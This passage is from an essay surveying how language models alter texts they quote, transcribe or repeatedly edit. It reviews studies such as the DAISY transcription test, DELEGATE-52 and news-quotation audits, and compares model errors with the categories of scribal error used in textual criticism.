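Results for statutes may not carry over to technical standards, since a model's training data may cover a paid standard mainly through product brochures, textbooks and forum posts, which tend to paraphrase. Recitation may also be much more accurate for some parts of a standard than for others, because publishers often let readers preview the scope and definitions for free but charge for the requirements. A tester could compare recitation of free and paid clauses from the same standard. If models do much better on the free ones, a test based on previews would overstate how well they can quote the rest.

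*GPBam* released its scores and code but kept its exam cases private because of copyright. Researchers who test models on standards could do the same, and also publish the edition, the clause numbers and a description of each error, such as "minimum replaced by maximum". Others with a licensed copy of the standard could then check the results.

Testers would need to score answers differently when the quoted text contains numerical limits. Suppose a building rule reads, "The clear width of an escape door shall be not less than 850 mm where the room holds more than 60 people." If a model writes 800 instead of 850, ROUGE-L is still 0.95 and the character error rate is about 1%, but a builder who relied on the answer could install a door that breaks the rule. If the model writes 900, ROUGE-L is the same and the character error rate rises to about 2%, but the door would be legal, though wider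 than necessary.

A checker should compare each number together with its unit, its direction ("not less than") and its condition ("more than 60 people"). It should also distinguish a change of value from a change of form. Changing "850 mm" to "85 cm" keeps the meaning, but the result isn't an exact quotation. In a table, a correct number in the wrong row gives a wrong limit, and a comparison that ignores layout might miss the error.

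Models may also recall numbers less accurately than the words around them. A model that only partly recalls a clause can often rebuild "shall be not less than" from similar clauses, but 850 and 800 both fit the grammar. Errors could then concentrate in the limits, where they do the most damage. This is a prediction from how models generate text, and a tester could check it by comparing error rates for numbers and words in the same clauses.

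Revisions make the problem worse because a new edition may change a single limit and leave the rest of the clause alone, so a language model may keep producing the old number. Local authorities often adopt a model building code with their own amendments, so a tester may need the place and date as well as the edition to identify the correct text.

Clinical guidelines are often free to read, but publishers can update a web page without keeping the old version, so a tester should save a dated copy before asking any questions. The clinical-guideline test described earlier does not measure recitation from memory. A recitation test would have to withhold the guideline and ask for a named recommendation, including its dose, age limits and exceptions. Clinicians could then judge which changes would alter treatment, since small edits such as replacing "should" with "may" or moving a decimal point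 carry very different risks.

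## Copying a text the model has been given

Giving a model the source text prevents most alterations, but not all. In the most detailed test of plain transcription, a model changed only a few words of a 317-page report. Most of those changes replaced something odd with something more usual, which makes them easy to miss. Models do worse when they also have to find the passage, fit it into an answer or edit the document around it.

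### Transcribing a 317-page report

The DAISY Consortium works on books for people who cannot read ordinary print, and its members often have to convert PDFs into other formats. Its *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* tests Gemini Flash 3.5, a Google model that can read page images, on converting the final report of a Canadian inquiry into a mass shooting. The test uses the PDF's text layer, the text a reader can select and copy, as the reference.

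The testers kept only paragraphs of at least 100 characters and left out tables. They matched each reference paragraph with its counterpart in Gemini's output and compared the two word by word. This gave them 1,404 matched blocks totaling about 70,000 words.

The two texts differed in 3.34% of their words, but most of the errors were in the reference. Its text layer kept about 478 end-of-line hyphens inside words ("estab-lished") and had about 175 wrong letters, as in "COvID-19". Gemini read the page images and got these right.

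DAISY itemises about 660 faults, but 3.34% of 70,000 words is about 2,340. One fault can produce several differing words, and poor alignment can add false differences, but DAISY does not reconcile the two totals. The more reliable figure is the four real changes left after the testers checked each remaining difference against the printed page.

| Printed page | Gemini's output | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
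| "enable theme to provide" | "them" | Typing error corrected |
| "would came back to visit" | "come" | Grammar corrected |
| Mi'kmag'ki | Mi'kmaq'ki | Indigenous name respelled |
| Mae (a surname) | Mac | Name misread |

With the original prompt, the model made about one change per 17,500 words. That prompt did not ask for a verbatim copy, so the testers added a rule to transcribe "character for character" and leave even obvious mistakes alone. They then ran the conversion five times. One run had no changes, three had one and one had two, for an average of one change per 70,000 words.

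The five remaining changes were two corrections of "came", one of "provided" and two respellings of Mi'kmaq terms. DAISY says no run altered names or places, but its list of changes includes respelled proper nouns. In an inquiry report or a book of scripture, the spelling of a name is part of the exact text.

These rates may not carry over to statutes and standards. The test covered one report in modern prose, and it excluded tables and short paragraphs, where many technical limits and legal subsections appear. A carefully edited statute also has few typing errors for a model to correct, but an old Bible translation has unusual spellings and verb forms throughout, which could give a model many more chances to substitute familiar ones.

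### Fixed changes and shifting ones

The testers put the same report through several other conversion tools that include language models. Some of these tools made the same changes every time, while others made new ones in each run.

| Tool | Runs | Changes in every run | Changes in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Seven, including "denturist" to "dentist" and "Michaella" to "Michaela" | Misread letters, mostly in Mi'kmaq words |
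| Mistral OCR | 5 | The place name Portapique to "Portuguese", "Commr." to "Comm." and "theme" to "them" | The number of times "Portuguese" appeared, from three to five |
| Equalify Reflow | 5 | "Theme" to "them", and about 260 double quotation marks to single ones | Up to three paraphrases per run, and "Highway 4" to "Highway 2" once |
| Gemini with the strict prompt | 5 | None | Zero to two small changes |

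Marker made the same seven changes in all three of its price tiers. Equalify Reflow first extracts the text with conventional software, then has Claude edit each page by comparing it with the page image. In one run it changed "reading about the shootings" to "hearing about the shootings" and "wide-ranging" to "far-ranging", and in another it changed "firehall" to "firehouse". One of its five runs had no paraphrases.

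Running Marker twice and comparing the outputs would reveal none of the seven changes it makes consistently. The same check on Equalify Reflow would reveal most of the paraphrases but miss the changes involving "them" and the quotation marks.

ABBYY FineReader 14, an older text-recognition program without a language model, provided a more independent check. It preserved the report's wording, including the typing errors. Its seven mistakes involved accents and non-English letters, and only one remained after the testers turned on French. The testers also compared each conversion with the output of tools that give the same result every time. When those tools agreed on a word and the conversion differed, the testers treated the difference as a real alteration and checked the page.

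### Finding and copying one passage

To quote a passage, a model has to decide where it begins and ends, which it doesn't have to do when transcribing a whole document. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested requests for particular passages from contracts, scientific papers and computer code, and for random strings of characters. They turned off random sampling and counted an answer only if it matched the target exactly. The table gives the percentage of exact answers for two small models before and after fine-tuning on similar tasks.

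| Model | Contracts | Papers | Code | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 77.2 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 96.5 | 94.5 | 97.8 | 90.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 19.2 | 41.4 | 96.1 | 42.8 |
| Ministral-8B, fine-tuned | 98.6 | 92.4 | 99.6 | 98.0 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the larger models in the test, scored 56% on contracts. Besides copying the text, the model had to identify the right clause and put it in a structured data format, so a perfect copy of the wrong clause would fail. Fine-tuning greatly raised the small models' scores, so many of their original failures probably came from choosing the wrong clause or misformatting the answer.

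Some errors did come from the copying itself. In one random string, a model without fine-tuning changed "IPv" to "Ipv" but got the surrounding characters right. Another answer should have given a full laboratory procedure but stopped before the second sentence, which describes the control cells. A reader would see a complete sentence and have no reason to suspect that text was missing.

Zhang and colleagues also examined the scores that Qwen3-8B gave to each possible next token. They subtracted the score of the best alternative from the score of the token in the source:

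margin = score of the source token − highest score of any other token

Most correctly copied tokens had a large positive margin, while the margins of errors clustered around zero. When the source is in the input, a checker could therefore use small margins to decide where to look, although many low-margin tokens may still be correct. The team also built a decoding tool that adjusts these margins. Without fine-tuning, it raised the average share of exact answers across three models from 51.9% to 70.3%, so about 30% were still not exact.

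Models have more trouble finding the right provision in longer inputs. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *BLT*, gave models sections of the U.S. Code, the compilation of federal statutes, and asked for the exact text of one numbered provision. In a later version of the test, GPT-4o answered 91 of 100 requests correctly when the prompt fit within 4,000 tokens, and 30 of 100 when it filled most of a 128,000-token window. Fine-tuning raised the older GPT-3.5-turbo from 52% to 100% on the short prompts. These models are now out of date, but the results show that a model can return the wrong part of a law even when the law is in its input.

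Even newer models have trouble copying repetitive text. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings that used only two different symbols and were 128 to about 4,000 symbols long. Accuracy fell as the strings grew longer, often to well below 50%. In a separate test with strings of 1,000 symbols, accuracy also fell as the strings became more repetitive.

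Wen and colleagues suggest that the models mix two methods of copying. A model can track its position in the source, or it can find the place that matches what it has just written and continue from there. The second method fails when several places match. The team proved that even a two-layer network can in principle copy strings with repeated passages perfectly by position, so the weakness seems to come from the method that training favours.

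Authoritative texts repeat many phrases. In the King James Version, all 26 verses of Psalm 136 end with "for his mercy endureth for ever", so a model that used only the last few words to find its place could continue with the wrong verse. Verses also contain many distinctive words, which should make them easier to copy than strings of zeros and ones. The experiment did not include scripture or law, so this remains a prediction.

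Training for helpfulness may also lead models to change text they are copying. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that developers reward models for concise answers, which may lead the models to summarise or rearrange long, repetitive material.

### When the source contradicts what the model knows

A model may have learned an earlier version of the text it is copying. To test this, Blair-Stanek and colleagues altered provisions of the U.S. Code before putting them in the prompt. They changed a number by one where they could. Otherwise they changed a cross-reference or swapped "and" with "or" or "shall" with "may", and if none of these was possible they added a short opening phrase. They asked the model for the exact text, so the correct answer included the change.

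In 1,000 short prompts for each model, GPT-4-turbo returned the old wording 44 times, Claude 2.1 did so 17 times, GPT-4o 10 times and Google's chat-bison-32k 4 times. A lawyer who pasted in a newly amended law could therefore get the old law back, with no sign that the amendment was missing. Current models may do better. Researchers could easily repeat the test, since it needs only statutes and a program to alter them.

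Models also correct facts in a source. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, planted false names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts and asked models to summarise or rephrase them. They produced the false names either by asking GPT-4o for a different name of the same kind, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein, or by adding random noise to the original name's embedding and choosing the word whose embedding was closest to the result.

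For each planted false name, a program checked whether the answer contained that name, the original, both or neither. It counted a harmful correction when only the original appeared. The table gives the results for GPT-4o as percentages of all planted names. The last column, calculated from these figures, excludes cases where neither name appeared.

| Task and planting method | False name kept | Original restored | Both | Neither | Restored, if either name appeared |
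|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, random noise | 10.7 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 83.3 | 32 |
| Summary, chosen by GPT-4o | 18.7 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 78.3 | 10 |
| Rephrasing, random noise | 41.6 | 10.5 | 1.6 | 46.3 | 20 |
| Rephrasing, chosen by GPT-4o | 51.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 44.0 | 4 |

The headline rates for summaries look low partly because the summaries left out most names. GPT-4o restored up to a third of the names that did appear. The noise method reduces a name of several words to one word, so some of its replacements probably looked like mistakes. This may be why models reversed them more often.

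Omissions also exaggerate the effect of a name's position in the text. In summaries of texts altered with random noise, GPT-4o restored 11.8% of the names planted in the first quarter of a text and 1.0% of those in the last quarter. Li and colleagues suggest that models may pay more attention to the beginning, or that Wikipedia articles put their main points there. Among names that appeared in the summary, the rates are 41% and 21%, so the difference is about twofold rather than twelvefold.

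In the original test, a model might sometimes have restored a name by finding it elsewhere in the same text, not by remembering it. The team repeated part of the test without names that occurred more than once in a text. Among names from the first quarter that appeared in the summary, the restoration rate fell from 11% to 7%.

Larger models tended to correct more. In summaries of texts altered with random noise, GPT-4o restored 5.4% of the names and GPT-4o-mini 2.8%, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama restored 4.8% and the 1-billion-parameter version 1.9%. This fits the idea that a model with more knowledge can correct more of the changes. Telling the models to use only the given text roughly halved the rate.

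Both tasks asked for new wording rather than a quotation, so the percentages do not estimate how often a model would alter a quoted name. They do suggest that a model's knowledge can override its input. A quotation must preserve mistakes in the original, including those in laws. Blair-Stanek and colleagues note, for example, that Congress gave one section of the U.S. Code two subsections labelled (e). A model that changed the second label to (f) would misquote the law.

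### Quotations in answers about the news

Chatbots that search the web often quote sources in their answers, so they have to find a source, choose which words to quote and write the text around them. In February 2025, the BBC published a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. It gave them access to its website, asked them about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. Nieman Lab, a site about journalism, reported that 13% of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article.

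The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, then organised a larger study with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 organisations in 18 countries reviewed 2,709 answers that the free versions of the same four assistants gave to a shared set of questions in May and June 2025. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the accuracy of those quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which implies a combined rate of roughly one in ten for ChatGPT and Perplexity.

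The BBC's 13% is a share of quotations, while the later 12% is a share of answers, each of which may contain several quotations. The 12% also includes genuine quotations that the assistant attributed to the wrong person. Neither figure measures how often assistants silently alter quotations, because both include invented ones.

The published examples are more useful for seeing how the wording changed.

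| Assistant | Words in the source | Words in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation" | "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation" |
| Perplexity | EU membership criteria "are not up for negotiation" | EU membership criteria "remain unmet" |
| Gemini | "c'était pas" | "ce n'est pas" |

The first change keeps most of the meaning but makes a union leader sound more formal. The second changes a statement of principle into a judgement about Türkiye. The third comes from a French radio sketch in which the speaker drops the "ne" of the negative, as people often do in conversation. Gemini restored the "ne" and changed the tense, so the quotation is better as written French but no longer accurate.

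These rates are far higher than in the DAISY test, where Gemini made four changes in 70,000 words. One reason may be that the news assistants were writing answers, so they had to adapt their sources. They may also have worked from search snippets or secondhand reports. In one answer, ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling U.S. tariffs a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." The Canadian reviewer noted that several news outlets had reported that Trudeau denounced a "stupid" trade war, which was probably the source of the error. ChatGPT may have combined the quoted word with the outlets' paraphrase to make a new quotation.

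### Repeated editing

Errors can build up when one output becomes the next input. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces the largest test of this, DELEGATE-52, a benchmark built from real documents in 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and music notation. Each task has two steps, with the second undoing the first. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger.

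The main experiment chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, for each of 19 models. A separate program for each field compared the final document with the original and gave a score from 0 to 100. The programs ignored harmless changes such as rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg, but penalised a change from 200 g to 800 g.

The last column below shows what the score after 20 edits would have been if every round trip had done the same proportion of damage as the first. It is calculated from the score after two edits.

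| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | Expected after 20 at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39.4 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41.1 |

The damage slowed over time, so multiplying a short test's result would overstate the damage in a long one. But it did not stop, and GPT 5.4's score fell below 60 after 100 edits. Short tests can also rank models badly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

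Most of the damage came in a few large losses, not the steady decline that the average scores suggest. Laban and colleagues called a drop of at least ten points in one round trip a critical failure, and these failures accounted for about 80% of the total damage. GPT 5.4 had at least one in 55% of its runs. Weaker models mostly lost content, while the strongest models more often corrupted it. Corrupted content is probably harder for a user to notice than missing content.

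Scores were lower for longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Removing unrelated files from its input raised its score in the main experiment from 71.5 to 77.8.

The team also gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four scored lower with the tools, by an average of six points, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. A model with these tools can change one line and leave the rest of a file untouched, but the models often wrote out whole files again, which meant regenerating text that should have stayed the same. The tools were basic, and a better design might give different results.

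### Requested editing and plain copying

Every task in DELEGATE-52 requires a change to the text, so the results do not show that a model loses a quarter of a text by copying it 20 times. A low score can come from a failed edit, a failed attempt to undo it or damage to text that the edit should not have touched. In one accounting task, for example, the model converts amounts to euros and back, and rounding could change the last digit even if the model copies every figure faithfully. Tasks that required restructuring a whole document were also harder than local edits.

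To separate these causes, a tester could run a control chain of the same length for each document, with the single instruction to return the text unchanged. The damage in that chain would come from copying, and any extra damage in the main experiment would come from editing.

Tests of repeated translation have the same limitation. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly translated a text into other languages and back, each time starting from the previous output. Distortion grew with the number of rounds, and often with the number of languages or models. It also depended on which languages were used. Translation changes the wording by design, so these results are better evidence of changes in meaning than of changes in exact wording.

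The DAISY results allow a rough prediction of how changes would build up in plain copying if someone printed the output of one conversion, ran the printout through the same tool and repeated this 20 times. Marker would probably make most of its fixed changes in the first pass, since after turning "theme" into "them" it would have nothing more to correct there. Equalify Reflow could add new paraphrases in each pass, and two per pass would produce about 40 by the end. Gemini with the strict prompt averaged one change per run, so it might accumulate about 20, or fewer if it soon ran out of oddities to correct.

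In a test that saves every copy, smoothing should produce many changes at first and few later, while paraphrasing should keep adding them at a steady rate. Both could occur in the same chain of copies, so a tester should list the new changes at each step as well as measure the total difference from the original.

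## Classifying alterations by scribal error type

Copies can depart from their sources in other ways besides smoothing and paraphrasing. Manuscript scholars sort copyists' errors into types because each type has a usual cause, which helps an editor work out which wording came first. Most of their labels also fit the changes language models make, but the causes fit less well. Anyone classifying a model's alterations should therefore record what changed before deciding what caused it.

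### How copyists changed texts

A copyist looks at the exemplar, holds a few words in memory, writes them down and then finds the place again. Many errors happen at that last step. If two nearby phrases end in the same words, a copyist who has just written the first may look back at the second and leave out everything in between. Scholars call this homoeoteleuton, Greek for "similar ending". In 1 John 2:23, the clause about those who deny the Son and the clause about those who confess him both end in "has the Father" in Greek, and most manuscripts lack the second clause.

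A copyist who looks back at the wrong place can also repeat text, an error called dittography. Wallace, Clear and McGuire, in *Disturbing Dittographies*, describe a long example from Codex Washingtonianus, an early Gospel manuscript. Verses 54 and 56 of John 6 begin with the same ten Greek words. Partway through verse 56, the copyist returned to verse 54 and copied 24 words a second time.

The opposite error, haplography, is writing once what should appear twice. Sometimes nobody can tell which error occurred. In 1 Thessalonians 2:7, Paul describes himself and his companions as either "gentle" (*ēpioi*) or "little children" (*nēpioi*). The word before it ends in *n*, so a copyist could have doubled that letter or dropped one of a pair.

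The standard handbooks treat repetition as an accident of the eye. Metzger and Ehrman's *The Text of the New Testament* describes a copyist whose eye picks up the same words twice, and Vaganay's *Introduction to New Testament Textual Criticism* adds that readers usually notice because the repetition spoils the meaning. Wallace and colleagues give an exception from Romans 6:20, where a repeated phrase in one manuscript makes the verse say that its readers were "free from sin" when they were slaves of sin. The sentence is grammatical but theologically wrong.

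Other errors happen while the copyist holds the phrase in memory. The copyist may change the word order (transposition), as when "Christ Jesus" becomes "Jesus Christ", or replace a word with a synonym. A copyist who knows a similar passage by heart may write its wording instead, which scholars call assimilation or harmonisation. For example, many copies of Luke's short Lord's Prayer contain phrases from Matthew's longer one.

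Copyists also changed texts that they thought were wrong or incomplete. Mark 1:2 credits Isaiah with a quotation that opens with words from elsewhere in the Bible, and many manuscripts have "in the prophets" instead, which removes the difficulty. Margins held both corrections and comments, so a copyist could mistake a comment for missing text. Many scholars think the angel who stirs the pool in John 5:4 entered the text this way.

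Where manuscripts disagreed, some copyists kept both readings. At the end of Luke, the disciples are "praising God" in some manuscripts and "blessing God" in others, and many later copies combine them as "praising and blessing God". Copyists and printers also modernised spelling and grammar. The King James Version of 1611 has "loued" and "Sonne" in John 3:16, where modern printings have "loved" and "Son".

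### Matching the types to model outputs

The table lists each error type, with an example from the recitation and copying tests where there is one. The last column is conjecture, because none of those tests established why a model made a particular change.

| Type | Usual scribal cause | Documented model example | Possible cause in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip between similar endings | The eye returns to the second of two matching phrases | Untested in scripture, law and standards | The model continues from the wrong matching phrase |
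| Written once instead of twice | The copyist takes two identical words for one | Untested | Immediate repetition is rare in ordinary text, so it has a low probability |
| Written twice instead of once | The eye returns to an earlier place | Untested | The model continues from an earlier matching phrase |
| Transposition | The copyist remembers the words but not their order | ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard, Qur'an 17:81: "the truth" before its verb | Another word order is more common in the training data |
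| Synonym | The copyist remembers the sense but not the word | Equalify Reflow: "firehall" to "firehouse" | Both words are probable in the context |
| Easier reading | The copyist takes a difficult word for a mistake | Marker: "denturist" to "dentist" | The more common word is more probable |
| Assimilation to a parallel | The copyist knows the other passage by heart | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Lamentations 3:21: "therefore will I hope", from verse 24 | Similar surroundings make the parallel's wording probable |
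| Marginal note absorbed | The copyist takes a comment for missing text | Untested | Web pages and search results mix notes with the text |
| Two versions combined | The copyist knows both and keeps both | Llama 3.3 70B, John 3:16: "one and only begotten Son" | The training data contain both translations |
| Modernising | The copyist writes in the usage of the day | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lamentations 3:19: "my affliction" for "mine affliction" | Modern forms are more common in the training data |

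Some examples fit more than one row. Claude's "my affliction" looks like modernising, but the English Standard Version has the same words, so the model may have borrowed from a competing translation.

A coder also needs the source text to know which way a change went. *Transcribing old manuscripts*, from the Norwegian theological school MF, includes transcriptions of one Latin page by several models. ChatGPT wrote "possit" where Gemini wrote "poterit", a different form of the same verb, "can". For "especially", ChatGPT used the classical spelling "praecipue" and Gemini used the medieval "precipue". ChatGPT may have made the spelling more classical, or Gemini may have made it less so, and a coder can tell which only by checking the page.

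### Does the comparison with scribes hold?

Of the scribal errors, skipping has the most plausible counterpart in language models. Wen and colleagues suggest that models find their place by matching recent words. If so, models could lose their place much as the copyist of John 6 did. But the team's copying tests measured accuracy and did not sort the errors by type.

A direct test would ask a model to copy legal clauses that contain the same phrase twice, varying the length of the phrase and the distance between the two occurrences. If the model keeps its place by matching recent words, longer repeated phrases should produce more skips and repetitions. Line breaks should affect a copyist, whose eye moves over a page, but probably not a model that receives plain text. They could affect a model that reads page images.

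A model reciting a text has no exemplar to copy, so recitation resembles writing from memory more than copying. The biblical scholar David Carr studied differences between ancient copies in which both wordings make sense. According to *Interactive Tools and Tasks for the Hebrew Bible* (2016), these "good variants" include synonyms, changes of word order and different prepositions or particles. Carr attributes many of them to scribes who had memorised the text. Several of the altered Qur'an and Bible quotations fit this description, including the verse in which ChatGPT left out a one-letter prefix. A list of memory variants may therefore be a better guide to recitation than a list of copying errors.

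Fluency also affects the kind of error. In *Scribal Habits in Selected New Testament Manuscripts, Including those with Surviving Exemplars*, Farnes (2018) studied two medieval copies of a manuscript of Paul's letters in Greek and Latin. The copyists, who knew Latin better than Greek, often changed the Latin text to match the Vulgate, the standard Latin Bible, and rarely wrote nonsense. They made few mistakes in the Greek, but those often produced nonexistent words. Models are fluent in major languages, so their errors in those languages should mostly make sense, while they should garble more words in languages they know less well. In the DAISY test, most of Marker's misread letters were in Mi'kmaq words.

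Intention has no clear counterpart in a model, and scholars disagree about using it to classify even human copyists' changes. Wallace and colleagues quote Ernest Colwell, who objected to classifying readings by intention before establishing what was probable, and David Parker, who wrote that only complete nonsense "can safely be called accidental". Wallace and colleagues define dittography without reference to motive. In one manuscript of Revelation 18:2, the cry that Babylon has fallen appears three times instead of twice, and the copyist may well have wanted the emphasis.

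When a model changes a text, a coder can record whether its instructions allowed the change. Farnes describes two scribes with different habits who shared the copying of one of the Greek and Latin manuscripts. Both usually followed the same corrector and ignored corrections in the margin, and Farnes suspects that a patron told them to. A developer's hidden instructions could likewise give two different models the same habit, so a coder who sees only the user's request may wrongly attribute that habit to the models.

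### Finding a scribe's habits from singular readings

Scholars usually cannot compare a manuscript with the exemplar it was copied from, because most exemplars are lost. Colwell's solution, published in the 1960s, was to study singular readings, which are wordings found in only one known witness. These are more likely to come from a copyist than from the author. A scholar compares a manuscript with all the others, picks out its singular readings, sorts them by type and counts them. The counts show the scribe's habits, such as often dropping short words but rarely changing word order.

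Colwell used the method on three early papyri of the New Testament, and Royse (2010), in *Scribal Habits in Early Greek New Testament Papyri*, extended it to six, along with all their corrections. Royse counted 337 omissions and 130 additions, which suggests that scribes left words out more often than they added them. Editors had traditionally assumed the opposite, and so preferred the shorter of two readings. Wilson (2011), in *Scribal Habits in Greek New Testament Manuscripts*, also found more omissions (1,712) than additions (1,088) in a larger sample from manuscripts of many periods.

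Wilson also classified 2,279 singular readings by their effect. Wilson first identified the nonsense readings, then sorted the rest by whether they made the meaning harder or easier. If a reading did neither, Wilson checked whether it made the style harder or easier, and classed it as neutral if it did not.

| Effect of the singular reading | Share |
|---|---|
| Nonsense | 24% |
| Harder sense | 11% |
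| Harder style | 27% |
| Neutral | 30% |
| Easier style | 8% |
| Easier sense | 0.4% |

Eight readings made the sense easier, while 244 made it harder without becoming nonsense. Wilson found that 18 of the 2,538 singular readings in four earlier studies (0.7%) improved the sense. Scribes sometimes replaced hard readings with easier ones, as in Mark 1:2, but seemingly much less often than the textbook examples suggest.

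This is quite unlike the errors models made when copying. The tools in the DAISY test that corrected misprints and grammar behaved more like the correctors who went over a scribe's work. Nonsense made up 24% of the singular readings in Wilson's sample but 42% of those that someone had corrected, a share calculated from Wilson's counts. The DAISY sample is tiny, and counting models' readings as Wilson counted scribes' would give a firmer comparison.

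Some scribes resemble the paraphrasing tools. Wilson found 58 singular readings in Mark 2 in two manuscripts known for free wording, Bezae and Washingtonianus. Of these, 26 were neutral and none made the sense easier. Equalify Reflow's change from "wide-ranging" to "far-ranging" would also count as neutral.

### Objections to the method

A singular reading may come from a lost exemplar, in which case the method wrongly attributes it to the copyist. Gurry (2019), in *Colwell, Direct Copies, and Singular Readings in Dante*, discusses Federico Marchetti's work on a copy of Dante's *Comedy* whose exemplar survives. The copyist's own errors affect 0.06% of the verses. If the exemplar had been lost, the method would also have attributed to the copyist inherited changes that affect 17.6% of the verses, making a very careful scribe appear to have rewritten the poem.

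Farnes ran a similar check on New Testament manuscripts with surviving exemplars. The accuracy of the singular-readings method ranged from 40% to 93% depending on the manuscript. The error rate therefore varies too much for scholars to correct for it.

Royse had anticipated the problem and proposed treating the profile as that of a "complex scribe", meaning everyone in the line of copying whose changes survive only in that manuscript. If two scribes in that line each skip one passage per page, the surviving copy will have two skips per page. Marchetti replied, in the discussion under Gurry's post, that nobody can tell whether two scribes or ten produced the total. The profile may then describe the manuscript well enough, but it is weak evidence of any one person's habits.

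The method also misses changes that several scribes made. Gurry argues that most readings created by scribes are not singular, so a profile built from singular readings may be skewed. Barbara Aland, another textual scholar, similarly objected that the method leaves most of a papyrus unexamined. Wilson replied that Aland's alternative, comparing manuscripts with a modern edition, includes readings that are less likely to be errors. The edition's editors had also favoured shorter readings, which makes it a poor standard for measuring omissions.

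Easier readings might also be rare among singular readings because later copyists liked them and passed them on. To check, Wilson classified 750 readings found in only a few manuscripts and found that four (0.5%) made the sense easier. This is evidence against that explanation for readings that spread a little, but the sample would miss an improvement that spread to hundreds of manuscripts.

Incomplete records can distort a profile too. Some of the reference works Wilson used rarely listed nonsense readings, and Wilson estimates that full reporting would raise the share of nonsense readings from 24% to nearly 30%. Wilson's later book, also called *Scribal Habits in Greek New Testament Manuscripts* (2026), uses more than ten thousand readings and reassesses the methods of earlier studies.

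### Building a profile for a model

Scribes rarely copied a passage twice, but one of the scribes of Codex Sinaiticus, a Greek Bible, did so by accident. In 1 Thessalonians 2, the scribe jumped back eleven lines and copied 26 words again. Both copies came from the same exemplar, but according to Wallace and colleagues, the second has two spelling changes and one nonsense word.

Testers can get as many repeated copies from a model as their budget allows, and they usually have the reference edition, so they don't need singular readings to find the model's errors. They can compare every output with the reference, sort the differences by type and report how many of each type occur per 10,000 words. This is closer to what Farnes did with surviving exemplars than to Colwell's method, and it avoids blaming one model for errors it inherited.

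The profile should give both the number of distinct changes and the number of times each occurred. Marker's seven fixed changes occurred 49 times over seven runs, so counting only occurrences would obscure a paraphrase that appeared once. Counting only distinct changes would give a fixed error that affects every user no more weight than a rare slip.

The more accurately a model copies, the more text is needed to profile its alterations. If 24 of a model's 40 alterations are smoothing, the measured share is 60%, but a 95% interval runs from about 45% to 74%, even if the alterations are independent. Gemini made one change per 70,000 words with the strict prompt, so collecting 40 alterations at that rate would take about 2.8 million words. Recitation produces alterations much faster, but a recitation profile cannot replace a copying profile because the causes probably differ. A new prompt could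 also change the profile, as the strict one did for Gemini.

Running a model several times on the same page can also show where it is guessing. The online project Source Library found that a model's runs agreed more than 98% of the time on clean printed pages but far less on a tenth-century Greek manuscript, where the model filled in text it could not read properly.

Singular readings still help separate one model's errors from those that several models share. *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* describes a transcription of about 10,000 words in which disagreements between models exposed 106 errors, about 76% of those remaining. The other 33 went undetected. A tester who had no reference text and counted only the readings on which the models differed would leave those 33 errors out of every model's profile.

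A profile may contain clues about what the copyist had read. *Scribal Harmonisation as clue to Religious Identity?* (2019) mentions Royse's argument that the scribe of one papyrus was certainly a Christian, partly because the scribe assimilated passages to parallels elsewhere in the New Testament. Similarly, if a model's quotations from the New International Version keep shifting towards the wording of the English Standard Version, the model has probably learned the second text or something close to it, though this would not show where the model found it.

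### How reliably people and models assign types

Brooks and colleagues' collection of errors in the works of Michael Psellos shows that it can be hard to decide whether a word is an error, even before classifying it. A specialist spent more than 100 hours on 1,000 suspicious words and identified 42 digitisation errors, 114 errors in printed editions and 61 scribal errors, though Brooks and colleagues treat the scribal labels as preliminary. The specialist could not confirm another 237 possible scribal errors, almost four times the number labelled as scribal errors.

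These labels give the stage at which an error entered the text, not its mechanism. A scribal error in the collection could be a skip, a repetition or a grammatical slip. The way the team chose the words also favours some mechanisms over others. For each word *w*, a language model trained on Greek calculated this ratio from the surrounding text:

score = highest probability of any word within one character edit of *w* / probability of *w*

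A high score means that changing one letter would make the word much more expected. In one example, the specialist argued that the article *to* should be *tou*, because Psellos uses the verb in that sentence with the genitive case. The score suits slips of this kind but is poor at finding missing lines, changes of word order or synonyms with different letters, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common those errors are.

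Psellos is also a fairly easy author to test models on. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a volume on machine learning and his works, notes that they are easier for people and machines than less disciplined Greek, and that about a million of his words exist in digital form. Even so, GPT-4 scored 0.52 at picking out the scribal errors, barely better than chance. That result is from 2024, and newer models may do much better.

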